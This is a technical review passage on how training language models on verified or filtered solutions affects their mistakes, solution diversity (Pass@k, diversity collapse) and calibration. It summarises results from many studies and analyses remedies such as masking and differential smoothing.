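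Qin and colleagues found two reasons why the search-trained model did worse than the clean-solution model on Countdown. First, it copied the search program's habits and made more mistakes on the problems where the program had made more. The clean-solution model needed at most ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve, far fewer than the program needed. Second, the search-trained model wrote out every step, including those it could have worked out silently. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from its training traces, it performed about as well as the clean-solution model. Training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but it still did not outperform the clean-solution model.

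Making independent attempts can replace recovering from mistakes only if there is a way to identify the right answer at test time. This is easy in Countdown and Sudoku, but often not in other tasks. The search-trained models also gained more from later reinforcement learning, during which they found strategies absent from their training data. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), reinforcement learning failed on Sudoku by itself and after a warm-up on short solutions, which is further evidence that some tasks need examples of search first.

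### When imitating exploration does harm

Li and colleagues give the strongest opposing evidence. They collected solutions to the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. They then fine-tuned four student models on each model's solutions. Students trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions averaged 4.8 to 5.3 points higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's in three cases and 21 points higher in the fourth, although DeepSeek-R1's solutions were easier to fit. Neither longer training nor allowing longer outputs closed the gap.

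The two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, explored differently. A language model labelled 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps as proposing a new approach, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. In 53% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal with another without first working out the consequences, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 34%. The students picked up their teachers' habits, and DeepSeek-R1's students sometimes returned to dead ends they had already tried.

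Li and colleagues then removed the 10% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions in which the largest share of steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". This raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points, depending on the student and its length limit. Removing the 10% with the smallest share lowered accuracy slightly. The solutions removed in these tests had little overlap with the longest ones, whose removal had done so much damage. Long work on a hard problem therefore seems worth imitating, but rapid switching between undeveloped ideas does not.

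Mistakes can also hurt an agent's performance after it has noticed them. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), failed actions that stayed in an agent's history were associated with lower success later, and removing them improved the agent's chances. Reinforcement learning that also favoured attempts with fewer failed actions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, from 31.2% to 41.2%. Ideally, an agent would know how to recover from mistakes but rarely make them. Ordinary training to imitate repaired attempts works against this, because the student learns to make the mistake as well as correct it.

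### Keeping a mistake in view without imitating it

Masking lets the student learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. During fine-tuning, the mistaken step stays in the text that the student reads, but the developers leave it out of the loss, so training does not make that step more probable. In the equation above, they would mask lines 2 and 3 and train on the rest, so the student would learn to write line 4 after the mistake.

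Slinko and colleagues used a language model to mark the harmful steps in 5,000 failed attempts, masked those steps, and added the failures to 5,000 successes. The model trained on both fixed 32.2% of bugs, compared with 30.9% for successes alone, with a 95% interval on the gain of 0.4 to 2.3 points. Pass@7 was 45.8% in both cases, so the masked failures made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of bugs it could fix.

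Masking also works inside accepted trajectories. *ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took a 35-billion-parameter model that had finished a training run and fine-tuned it again on successful solutions saved from earlier in that run. A second model reviewed each solution, rejected those with no part worth imitating, and selected passages to train on from the rest.

| Further training | Average score on six benchmarks |
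|---|---|
| None | 58.40 |
| All accepted solutions | 57.70 |
| Reviewed solutions, without masking | 58.49 |
| The same reviewed solutions, with masking | 62.20 |

The last two rows differ only in the mask, so masking accounts for 3.7 points. After a separate run of reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, masking added only 0.66 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the model improved from 64.2% to 68.4% with review and masking, and to 65.2% with all accepted trajectories.

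In about 70% of the sampled mathematics solutions, the masked passages were mainly mistakes that the model later corrected. In code, they were mainly redundant exploration. A policy that passes more often does not necessarily write cleaner solutions. As reinforcement learning went on, the masked share of accepted text fell only from 11.6% to 9.3% in mathematics and rose from 22.7% to 28.1% in code.

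Results depend on what gets masked. When Slinko and colleagues masked steps in the successful attempts as well as the failed ones, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. Their marking model found only 28% of the steps that human labellers considered harmful, and 40% of the steps it marked were not harmful according to the labellers. It was also instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path, so it may have masked useful exploration. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used a simpler rule that doesn't require judging each step against a correct path. It masked actions that produced an error message, except when the agent was running tests or reproducing a bug, and gained over two points.

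All these methods use mistakes that happened to be in the data. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student begins each attempt and a stronger expert model takes over partway. The developers mask the student's part and keep the attempt if it passes the tests. The student therefore sees how the expert continues from situations the student gets into, which recordings of the expert alone might never include.

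### Failures as negative examples

Failed attempts can also show a model what to avoid. GRPO uses them this way when it gives a failed attempt a negative advantage. With a fixed dataset, reversing the sign of the imitation loss trains the model to lower log p for each failure, but log p has no lower limit. Halving the probability of a failure reduces the loss by 0.69 whether that probability was one in ten or one in a billion, so training can keep lowering the probability of text that the model would almost never write, and damage its other behaviour.

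Preference methods limit this by comparing a success with a failure on the same problem. Direct preference optimisation, the best known, minimises

−log σ(β × [change in log p(success) − change in log p(failure)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is a constant and the changes are relative to the model before this training. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − σ. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to about 0.02 when the quantity inside σ reaches 4, so training largely stops pushing on pairs it has already separated. Only the difference matters, however, so the success may become less probable as long as the failure falls further.

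Penalizing a whole failed attempt also penalizes its sound steps. If 12 of 50 steps were mistakes, training also makes the other 38 less likely, and successful attempts offset this only where they contain similar steps.

Labs can instead turn failures into new successes. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) rewrites the instruction for a failed trajectory so that the trajectory correctly demonstrates a different task, and reports gains of 7.6 to 11.4% over training on successes alone. *FailForge* (2026) takes software tasks on which every attempt failed, extracts a written skill from the failures, and gives that skill to the model as guidance for another try. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.6 points over ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and all of the gain came from tasks that the ordinary method had discarded.

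Training a verifier requires failed attempts, because a model that saw only accepted solutions could score perfectly in training by accepting everything. Chandra and colleagues cite work that trains verifiers on both right and wrong solutions, then uses the verifiers to choose among several attempts at test time. The same right-or-wrong labels can also be used for calibration.

### Verifiers that learn only from an expert

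Even data that includes both successful and failed attempts is not always enough. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. When the verifier rejects a step, the model proposes another, which may depend on the earlier verdicts. The verifier can make a soundness error by accepting a wrong step, or a completeness error by rejecting a correct one.

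Suppose a lab trains a verifier to check a model's proposed steps, using transcripts in which a perfect expert did the checking. The transcripts contain right and wrong steps, all correctly labelled. But the expert never rejects a correct step, so no transcript shows what the model proposes after a wrongful rejection. The trained verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, and it then has to judge proposals unlike any in its training data.

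Balcan and colleagues prove that this can be costly by constructing a model that exploits the gap. It usually draws its steps from a large pool in which exactly one step is wrong, and occasionally from a small pool in which a fixed share are wrong. After a wrongful rejection, it proposes the one wrong step from the large pool at least half the time. The training transcripts cover only part of the small pool and probably never include that wrong step. The verifier must nevertheless have some policy for steps it has not seen:

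- If it rejects most unseen steps from the large pool, it constantly rejects correct steps.
- If it accepts most unseen steps from both pools, it accepts wrong ones from the small pool.
- If it accepts those from the large pool and rejects those from the small one, some of its rejections are wrongful. The model then proposes the wrong step from the large pool, and the verifier is likely to accept it.

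With m transcripts, the verifier therefore has either a completeness error above a fixed constant or a soundness error of at least a constant times d/m, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of steps that the candidate verifiers could label in every possible way. If the verifier instead trains on expert-labeled proposals that follow its own verdicts, its soundness error is about 1/m and its completeness error about d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

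With d = 1,000 and target error rates of 1% for soundness and 10% for completeness, learning from expert transcripts would require about 100,000 examples and interactive training about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. More transcripts keep reducing the error, so imitating the expert does not fail completely. The theorem also concerns a model built to be difficult, and does not show how often real language models react to wrongful rejections in this way.

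Interactive training does not always need a live expert. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the lab has stored them all, a program can label any partial solution by checking whether any of them begins with it.

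## Why the variety of solutions shrinks

Keeping only correct solutions doesn't by itself make them less varied. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts: 30% by algebra, 8% by drawing a diagram and 2% by an unusual substitution. Exact success conditioning divides each of these probabilities by the success rate, 0.4, which gives 75%, 20% and 5%. Algebra is still 15 times as common as the substitution. Dymetman's filtered model preserves relative probabilities in the same way.

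In practice, trained models often lose variety, which researchers call diversity collapse. The usual sign is that training raises Pass@k for small k and lowers it for large k. Pass@k can fall because a strategy that is optional on one problem may be the only one that works on another. Suppose a test problem can be solved only by the substitution. A model that tries the substitution in 5% of attempts will almost certainly solve the problem within 128 attempts. If training cuts that rate to 0.1%, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts falls to 12%. Meanwhile, the model succeeds more often on its first attempt at problems that algebra can solve, so Pass@1 can rise.

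### Drift from small samples

Variety shrinks partly because samples are finite. If a lab keeps eight accepted solutions to the first problem, the substitution, which has a 5% share, is missing from all eight 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Its average share is still 5%, because it makes up at least an eighth of the sample the rest of the time. But a model can still lose a strategy it has gained, and once it has lost one completely, it cannot sample it again.

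An idealised loop shows how quickly variety can shrink. In each round, the model writes eight correct solutions and is then refitted to reproduce them in exactly the same proportions. Let variety be the chance that two random solutions use different strategies, and suppose it starts at about 40%. Two solutions from the refitted model have a 1/8 chance of copying the same sample, in which case they use the same strategy. Otherwise they copy two independent samples, which differ as often as two solutions from the old model did. Expected variety therefore falls by one eighth per round, to about 51% of its starting value after five rounds. With 64 samples per round, it would still be at about 92%. Population geneticists use the same arithmetic to describe genetic drift, in which gene variants disappear from small populations by chance.

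Real training differs from this illustrative loop in ways that could slow the loss of variety. Fine-tuning doesn't reproduce eight samples exactly, and a model trained to use the substitution on other problems will probably keep some chance of using it on this one. Restarting from the base model each round, as Singh and colleagues did, may also preserve strategies that the latest samples lack.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, proved that the correct solutions a sample misses by chance are mainly rare ones. They analysed training that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where only correct solutions that appear in the sample earn the reward. The best policy multiplies the probability of each rewarded solution by e^(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. A correct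 solution missing from the sample is only rescaled, so it becomes less likely. Common solutions are more likely to be in the sample, an advantage that Gai and colleagues call selection bias.

They also describe a reinforcement bias. When the sample contains every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. In the example, exact conditioning adds 45 percentage points to algebra and 3 to the substitution, which widens the gap between them from 28 points to 70. But both probabilities grow by the same factor, 2.5, so their shares of the correct solutions stay the same. Reinforcement bias concentrates the model's output as a whole because wrong answers lose probability. In this analysis, the narrowing among correct solutions comes from selection bias.

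### Why repeated updates favour common solutions

Reinforcement learning can narrow the mix even with unlimited samples, because it draws new attempts after each update. In a simple example, a model has one adjustable score for each of the three strategies and one for failure, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning on a fixed batch moves each score in proportion to the strategy's share of the batch minus its current probability. At first this difference is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 for algebra and 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 for the substitution. After one large step, algebra makes up 81% of the model's correct solutions. Further steps on the same batch bring it back to 75%, its share of that batch. Reinforcement learning instead draws a new batch, in which algebra makes up 81% of the successes, and the next step raises its share further.

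Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derived the rate at which GRPO separates two correct solutions with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

expected change in log(p₁/p₂) = η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of a correct attempt and K is the number of attempts per problem. The more common solution extends its lead, and does so faster as the lead grows. The reward does not counteract this, because a model that always uses algebra gets the same reward as one that uses all three strategies equally. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO converged on one of them even when all three started equally likely, and chance determined which. A solution is unlikely to recover once its probability is far below 1/K. With eight attempts per problem, a solution with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than 1% of batches.

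Researchers disagree about how training on failed attempts affects variety. When an update makes an error less likely, the probability it loses must go to other continuations. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score of each alternative token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most common alternatives gain most. By contrast, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on successes sharpens existing correct patterns, while training on failures encourages exploration. Both effects of failures are possible, because suppressing a very common mistake frees a lot of probability even if the rarest alternatives receive little of it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on successes, so it gets neither effect directly.

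### How narrowing spreads between problems

A model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes algebra more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses this effect in reinforcement learning without a verifier, where the model's own majority answer serves as the reward. Sharpening specific to one problem slows in proportion to the number of training problems, but sharpening in a direction the problems share does not. Adding problems therefore may not dilute a preference that applies across them. The paper also found a protective form of generalisation, under which adding data may no longer cause collapse. These results apply only by analogy to training with a verifier, where the reward depends on correctness.

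Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the loss of variety directly on Countdown, where a program can list every correct solution to a problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all correct solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
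| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Variety rose at first because the untrained model put fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format. It then fell by two thirds. The model still solved 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the solutions it had found then. Coverage also halved on problems it solved at every checkpoint, so failures on hard problems do not explain all of the loss.

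Most of the change was in the first arithmetic step. The model became less likely to begin certain solutions, even as it got better at finishing them. In some attempts, Zhou and Li wrote an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and the model continued from there. The final model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 21.2% of these attempts, up from 11.3% at step 50. When the opening wasn't supplied, the final model produced such a solution in only 1.8% of attempts.

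### What repeated attempts reveal

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On MinervaMath, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

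A base model that writes more varied answers might reach the right number by accident. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The trained model's more predictable word choice doesn't fully explain the gap either. Raising its sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped slightly, but it still trailed at large k, since random wording doesn't restore a strategy that the model no longer starts.

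The pattern extends to agents. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. On WebShop, a simulated online store, they sorted tasks by how often a 31-billion-parameter model solved them in 128 attempts.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
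|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks but more than tripled the share it never solved. The base model overtook the post-trained model after about three attempts per task. In a 4-billion-parameter pair from the same family, the base model had not caught up after 128 attempts, which suggests that larger models have more coverage to lose.

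Oh and colleagues summarise the effect as a "sharpening tax", which compares how much a base model and its post-trained version gain from extra attempts. For each model, they average the difference between Pass@K and Pass@k over all k below K, then divide by 1 − Pass@1, the room for improvement. The tax is the base model's result minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. A positive tax means that retries help the post-trained model less, but that model does not necessarily solve fewer tasks. The researchers gave only the base models a custom prompt and more forgiving handling of tool calls, though the post-trained models did worse with the same help. The models' developers did not fully disclose their training, so the losses may come from supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

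### When training continues for too long

Much of the loss of variety can come after benchmark accuracy has stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, so the training score didn't show the drop in Pass@256.

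The formula for Pass@k shows why most updates could not have helped at k = 256. A small increase in the success rate p raises Pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. This multiplier is 256 for a problem the model never solves, but less than one in a trillion for a problem it solves one time in eight, because 256 attempts already succeed almost every time. Training on the latter problem can still raise Pass@1, but it can only lower Pass@256, by changing how the model answers other problems.

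To test this, Chen and colleagues trained separate models, each on problems solved a particular number of times in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no equivalent of this remedy, because a problem with no successes gives the model nothing to imitate. Chen and colleagues' models learned from those problems only by making failed attempts less likely. More attempts would have solved many of them. A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of producing no success in eight attempts, but 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it.

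In longer runs, accuracy itself can collapse. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families with five reinforcement learning recipes. With every recipe, accuracy dropped abruptly after a period of apparent progress. They explain the drop with two theorems about strategies, which they define as groups of attempts that a training update tends to reinforce or suppress together. On MATH-500, these groups roughly matched the solution methods that a language model identified.

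The first theorem states that, as long as accuracy stays between 0 and 1, training eventually puts nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy across many different problems. Training therefore reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer sustain that accuracy. The proofs assume particular relations between the learning rate, the length of attempts and other settings, and they don't cover rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. The first result also holds only with high probability, so some runs may not collapse.

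Two of the five recipes included a penalty for moving away from the base model, yet their solutions still became less varied. Huang and colleagues prove that a penalty of fixed strength fails to prevent this when one strategy's reward is far enough above the others'. Yue and colleagues found that a small KL penalty left Pass@1 about the same and made Pass@128 much lower.

### When filtered training increases variety

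Several results seem to contradict diversity collapse. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the model fine-tuned with ReST-EM beat its base model at every k, and self-distillation on code has also raised coverage. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RLVR on school arithmetic problems. Its first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its Pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

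*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) is the closest test of the loop itself. Strozzi gave a 4-billion-parameter model two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and had it write a program that should also work on other inputs. An exact interpreter checked the programs. Strozzi then fine-tuned the model on its own correct programs and repeated the process. The number of distinct correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05.

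The trained model nevertheless lost coverage when it had more attempts.

| Test | Base model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, Pass@8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier tasks, Pass@64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks, Pass@8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder tasks, Pass@64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The base model also outscored the trained model at 64 attempts in three further training runs, on both sets of tasks. Raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 on the easier tasks added 22 points to the base model's score and only 8.5 to the trained model's.

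The two measures of variety can move in opposite directions. The first counts distinct correct programs, and only for tasks that the model solved while generating training data. A model that passes more often produces more correct programs per task, so the number of distinct ones can rise even if each new attempt is more predictable. Pass@64 also covers tasks on which the model's usual approaches fail. A lab that monitors only the variety of its accepted programs could therefore miss a drop in pass@64.

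The number of attempts may also explain part of the disagreement between studies. Oh and colleagues found one crossover at about three attempts. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, a GRPO model was 0.7 points ahead of its base model at 2,048 attempts and fell behind only at 3,072. Researchers who stopped at 256 attempts would have reported that training increased coverage.

Rising coverage can also reflect repairs to formatting, as in the early stage of Zhou and Li's run. Chen and colleagues found that more lenient rules for locating the final answer raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so some of the answers marked wrong were correct but badly presented. Unlike long reinforcement learning runs, ReST-EM has few rounds, a fixed dataset in each round and a cap on solutions per problem. The sampling arithmetic suggests that the first two limit narrowing but the cap does not,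 because it leaves fewer samples in which a rare strategy could appear.

### Whether training adds abilities or only sharpens them

Falling Pass@k has led to a dispute about what this kind of training can achieve. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but adds no new kinds of reasoning. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every k, so comparing Pass@k can detect a gain.

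Bangera and Gupta reach the same conclusion by training simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, which suggests that RLVR had not improved the model's internal representation of mistakes. However, the run improved the model's accuracy by only three points, so there may have been little change to find.

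Chen and colleagues object that a net fall in Pass@256 can hide real gains. Of 976 test problems, the base model failed to solve 265 in 256 attempts. The final model solved 38 of these but failed 152 that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are noise, because a model that rarely solves a problem may solve it once in one test and never in the next. Chance is unlikely to explain five or more successes in one test and none in the other. Only 3 of the 38 gains met that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence for some new solutions is real but much weaker than the evidence for lost ones.

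The strongest opposing case Strozzi discusses is ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run with varied tasks and regular resets of the reference model. It raised Pass@k at every k and solved problems the base model had never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning, with a curriculum, can take a model beyond its base. Strozzi replies that zero successes may only reflect too few samples. In the text-transformation tasks, every kind of program that seemed impossible had at most five test cases, and the same kinds proved solvable when Strozzi measured them on more tasks.

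Part of the dispute depends on what counts as an ability. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts even a very weak model would solve everything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an ability is new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it does so 12% of the time. This is sharpening, because the base model could already do every step, but a user would see the task go from impossible to feasible.

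The Countdown results also don't fully support either side. Zhou and Li's model got better at completing solutions from openings they supplied, so training did more than change which openings the model chose. But the model used this skill on fewer kinds of solution.

The case for sharpening is stronger for rejection-sampling fine-tuning than for long reinforcement learning runs. The method imitates only solutions that the model has already written, so it can reach new ones only if the model generalises from them. Strozzi found no sign of such generalisation in two rounds, though Pass@8 was still improving on the harder tasks. Most of these experiments used models with at most about 30 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they don't show what longer and more varied training can achieve.

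### Rewarding rare correct solutions

If reinforcement learning favours common solutions, one remedy is to give rare ones a larger reward. Gai and colleagues' version, differential smoothing, changes GRPO's advantage A for each attempt:

- for a correct attempt, A − γ₁ × log p(attempt)
- for a wrong attempt, A + γ₂ × log p(attempt)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ are small and positive. Because log p is negative, a rare correct solution gets a larger bonus than a common one, and a rare mistake gets a larger penalty.

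In the simpler setting with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy without the bonus keeps the three strategies' shares of correct solutions at 75%, 20% and 5%. With the bonus, each share becomes proportional to its old value raised to the power 1 − γ₁/β. If γ₁ is half of β, the shares are proportional to the square roots of their old values, which gives 56%, 29% and 15%. If γ₁ equals β, all three strategies become equally common.

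On five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than GRPO at Pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points higher at Pass@64. In the comparison that ran to 8,192 attempts, GRPO finished 3.8 points below the base model and differential smoothing finished 1.6 points above it.

Treating right and wrong attempts differently matters because a general reward for randomness also encourages varied mistakes. Gai and colleagues found that such a reward lowered Pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 distinct correct solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised Pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown problems, which averaged 15.7. Extra randomness therefore helps most when a problem has many correct solutions.

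Lochab and colleagues aim directly for equal probabilities by adding a penalty for uneven shares among the correct solutions. The penalty moves some of GRPO's reinforcement from common solutions to rare ones. They argue that equal shares protect against the loss of a strategy. If algebra stopped working on a new set of problems, a model with the original shares would keep 25% of its successes, compared with 67% for a model with equal shares.

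In tests on three models and five benchmarks, the method raised Pass@64 on AIME24 by up to 10 points, or three problems, while Pass@1 stayed competitive. It also increased the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%. However, equal shares are not always desirable, because they give a clumsy correct solution as much weight as an elegant one, and a correct answer with flawed reasoning as much as a sound proof. If the verifier accepts flawed reasoning, the method would spread those errors along with the rare strategies.

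### Choosing which problems to train on

Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the mix of problems but not the reward. They use the number of successes in eight attempts to estimate how much each problem could still contribute to Pass@16, and weight it accordingly. Problems with no successes get 67% of the total weight, those with one get 23%, those with two or three share the rest, and those with four or more get none.

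The table compares this gating with simpler options. All three training methods use a form of REINFORCE that gives successes less weight than failures. Each cell shows Pass@1 followed by Pass@256.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5%; 96.2% | 28.5%; 78.5% | 24.4%; 80.9% | 7.4%; 53.3% |
| 20 epochs | 76.5%; 94.4% | 38.5%; 73.7% | 38.9%; 77.9% | 9.7%; 53.3% |
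| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0%; 96.6% | 36.3%; 77.4% | 36.0%; 79.4% | 9.1%; 53.3% |
| Gating by problem | 75.6%; 96.6% | 37.1%; 78.5% | 37.1%; 81.1% | 9.9%; 63.3% |

Gating kept Pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four benchmarks, but lowered Pass@1 by one or two points on three of them. Stopping early recovered much of the lost coverage with a quarter of the training. Each result comes from a single training run, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems.

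A lab that uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning could copy only part of this scheme, because the scheme gives two thirds of the weight to problems with no accepted solution. The lab could still stop early, drop problems that the model usually solves, and keep accepted solutions that use different methods.

Other remedies restore variety during sampling or after training. Oh and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on problems that seemed hard and lowered it on easy ones, which improved both accuracy and coverage in two agent environments. Huang and colleagues had another model suggest several methods for each problem, then kept any one method from dominating training. This approach scored up to 13.4 points higher than strong baselines on one model family and up to 11.5 points higher on another. Zhou and Li blended some of the final Countdown model's layers with the same layers from step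 50. The blended model found 37% more of the correct solutions with no loss of Pass@1, and needed no further training. Blending does require a checkpoint saved before the variety disappeared.

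## Why models become overconfident

As a model's solutions become less varied, it tends to reach the same answer every time it tries a problem. That looks like growing confidence, and if accuracy grows more slowly, the model becomes overconfident. But researchers use "confidence" for three different things, and filtering acts differently on each:

- the probability of an answer, such as the share of attempts at a problem that end in "12"
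- the model's judgement of its own answer, which is the probability that it replies "yes" rather than "no" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct
- the certainty the model expresses in words, either as a number ("I'm 80% sure") or through its tone

Users usually see the confidence a model expresses in words but not its probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that either can be well calibrated while the other is badly calibrated.

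The standard measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. But a low error doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Many studies therefore also measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

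### How filtering inflates the probability of an answer

Suppose answer A is right for 60% of a set of questions and answer B is right for the other 40%, but the model can't tell from the wording which answer a question needs. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40% on each question.

The model attempts each question once, and the lab keeps the right answers. Correct As make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of all attempts and correct Bs make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so 69% of the kept answers are A. A model that imitates these answers perfectly gives A a probability of 69%, although A is right for only 60% of the questions. Each further round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. After five rounds the model answers A 92% of the time, but its accuracy has risen only from 52% to 58%.

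The filter is working as intended here, because always answering A is the most accurate policy available. But the probabilities this policy assigns don't match how often each answer is correct.

Giving every question equal weight nearly removes the inflation. With eight attempts per question, almost every question has at least one right answer, and A's weighted share of the first accepted set is 60.4%. The inflation returns if many questions have no accepted answer, since the model's usual answer is wrong for most of those questions.

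### How a sure tone spreads

Suppose half of a model's attempts sound confident and are right 80% of the time, while the other half hedge and are right 40% of the time. The verifier accepts 60% of all attempts, and two thirds of those sound confident, up from half before filtering. The share rises because confident attempts pass more often, even though the verifier doesn't evaluate tone.

The effect on calibration depends on what the model does with new problems. Suppose it sounds sure on the half of problems for which it knows a suitable method, and is right on 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Fine-tuning raises the share of sure answers to 67% but teaches no new methods. The additional sure answers come from problems on which the model used to hedge, so they are still right only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy stays at 60%, but the accuracy of sure answers falls from 80% to 70%. Another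 round would raise the share of sure answers to 78% and lower their accuracy to 66%.

In this example, the model's tone transfers to new problems but its knowledge does not. On the training problems, exact success conditioning would make the model underconfident, because every answer would be right but a third would still hedge. This kind of overconfidence therefore appears only if confidence generalises better than accuracy. Weighting each problem equally would prevent it if the model's tone varied only from problem to problem and every problem had an accepted solution.

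### Missing mistakes and missing "I don't know"

With a perfect verifier, an accepted set contains no wrong answers, so it is useless for training a verifier or teaching a model to judge its own answers. A model trained only on these examples to state the probability that its answer is correct would learn to state 100%. Ordinary accepted sets don't include examples of the model judging its answers, so filtering affects its yes-or-no judgement only indirectly.

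A model may already favour its own answers when judging whether they are correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. They report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident when the answer is presented as their own.

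Filtering also removes honest abstentions if they earn no credit. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 70% of its attempts at a hard problem and guesses in the other 30%, and one guess in ten is correct. The verifier accepts 3% of the attempts, all of them guesses. Exact success conditioning would reduce the rate of "I don't know" on this problem to zero. RLVR also creates an incentive to guess, because only a guess can earn a reward.

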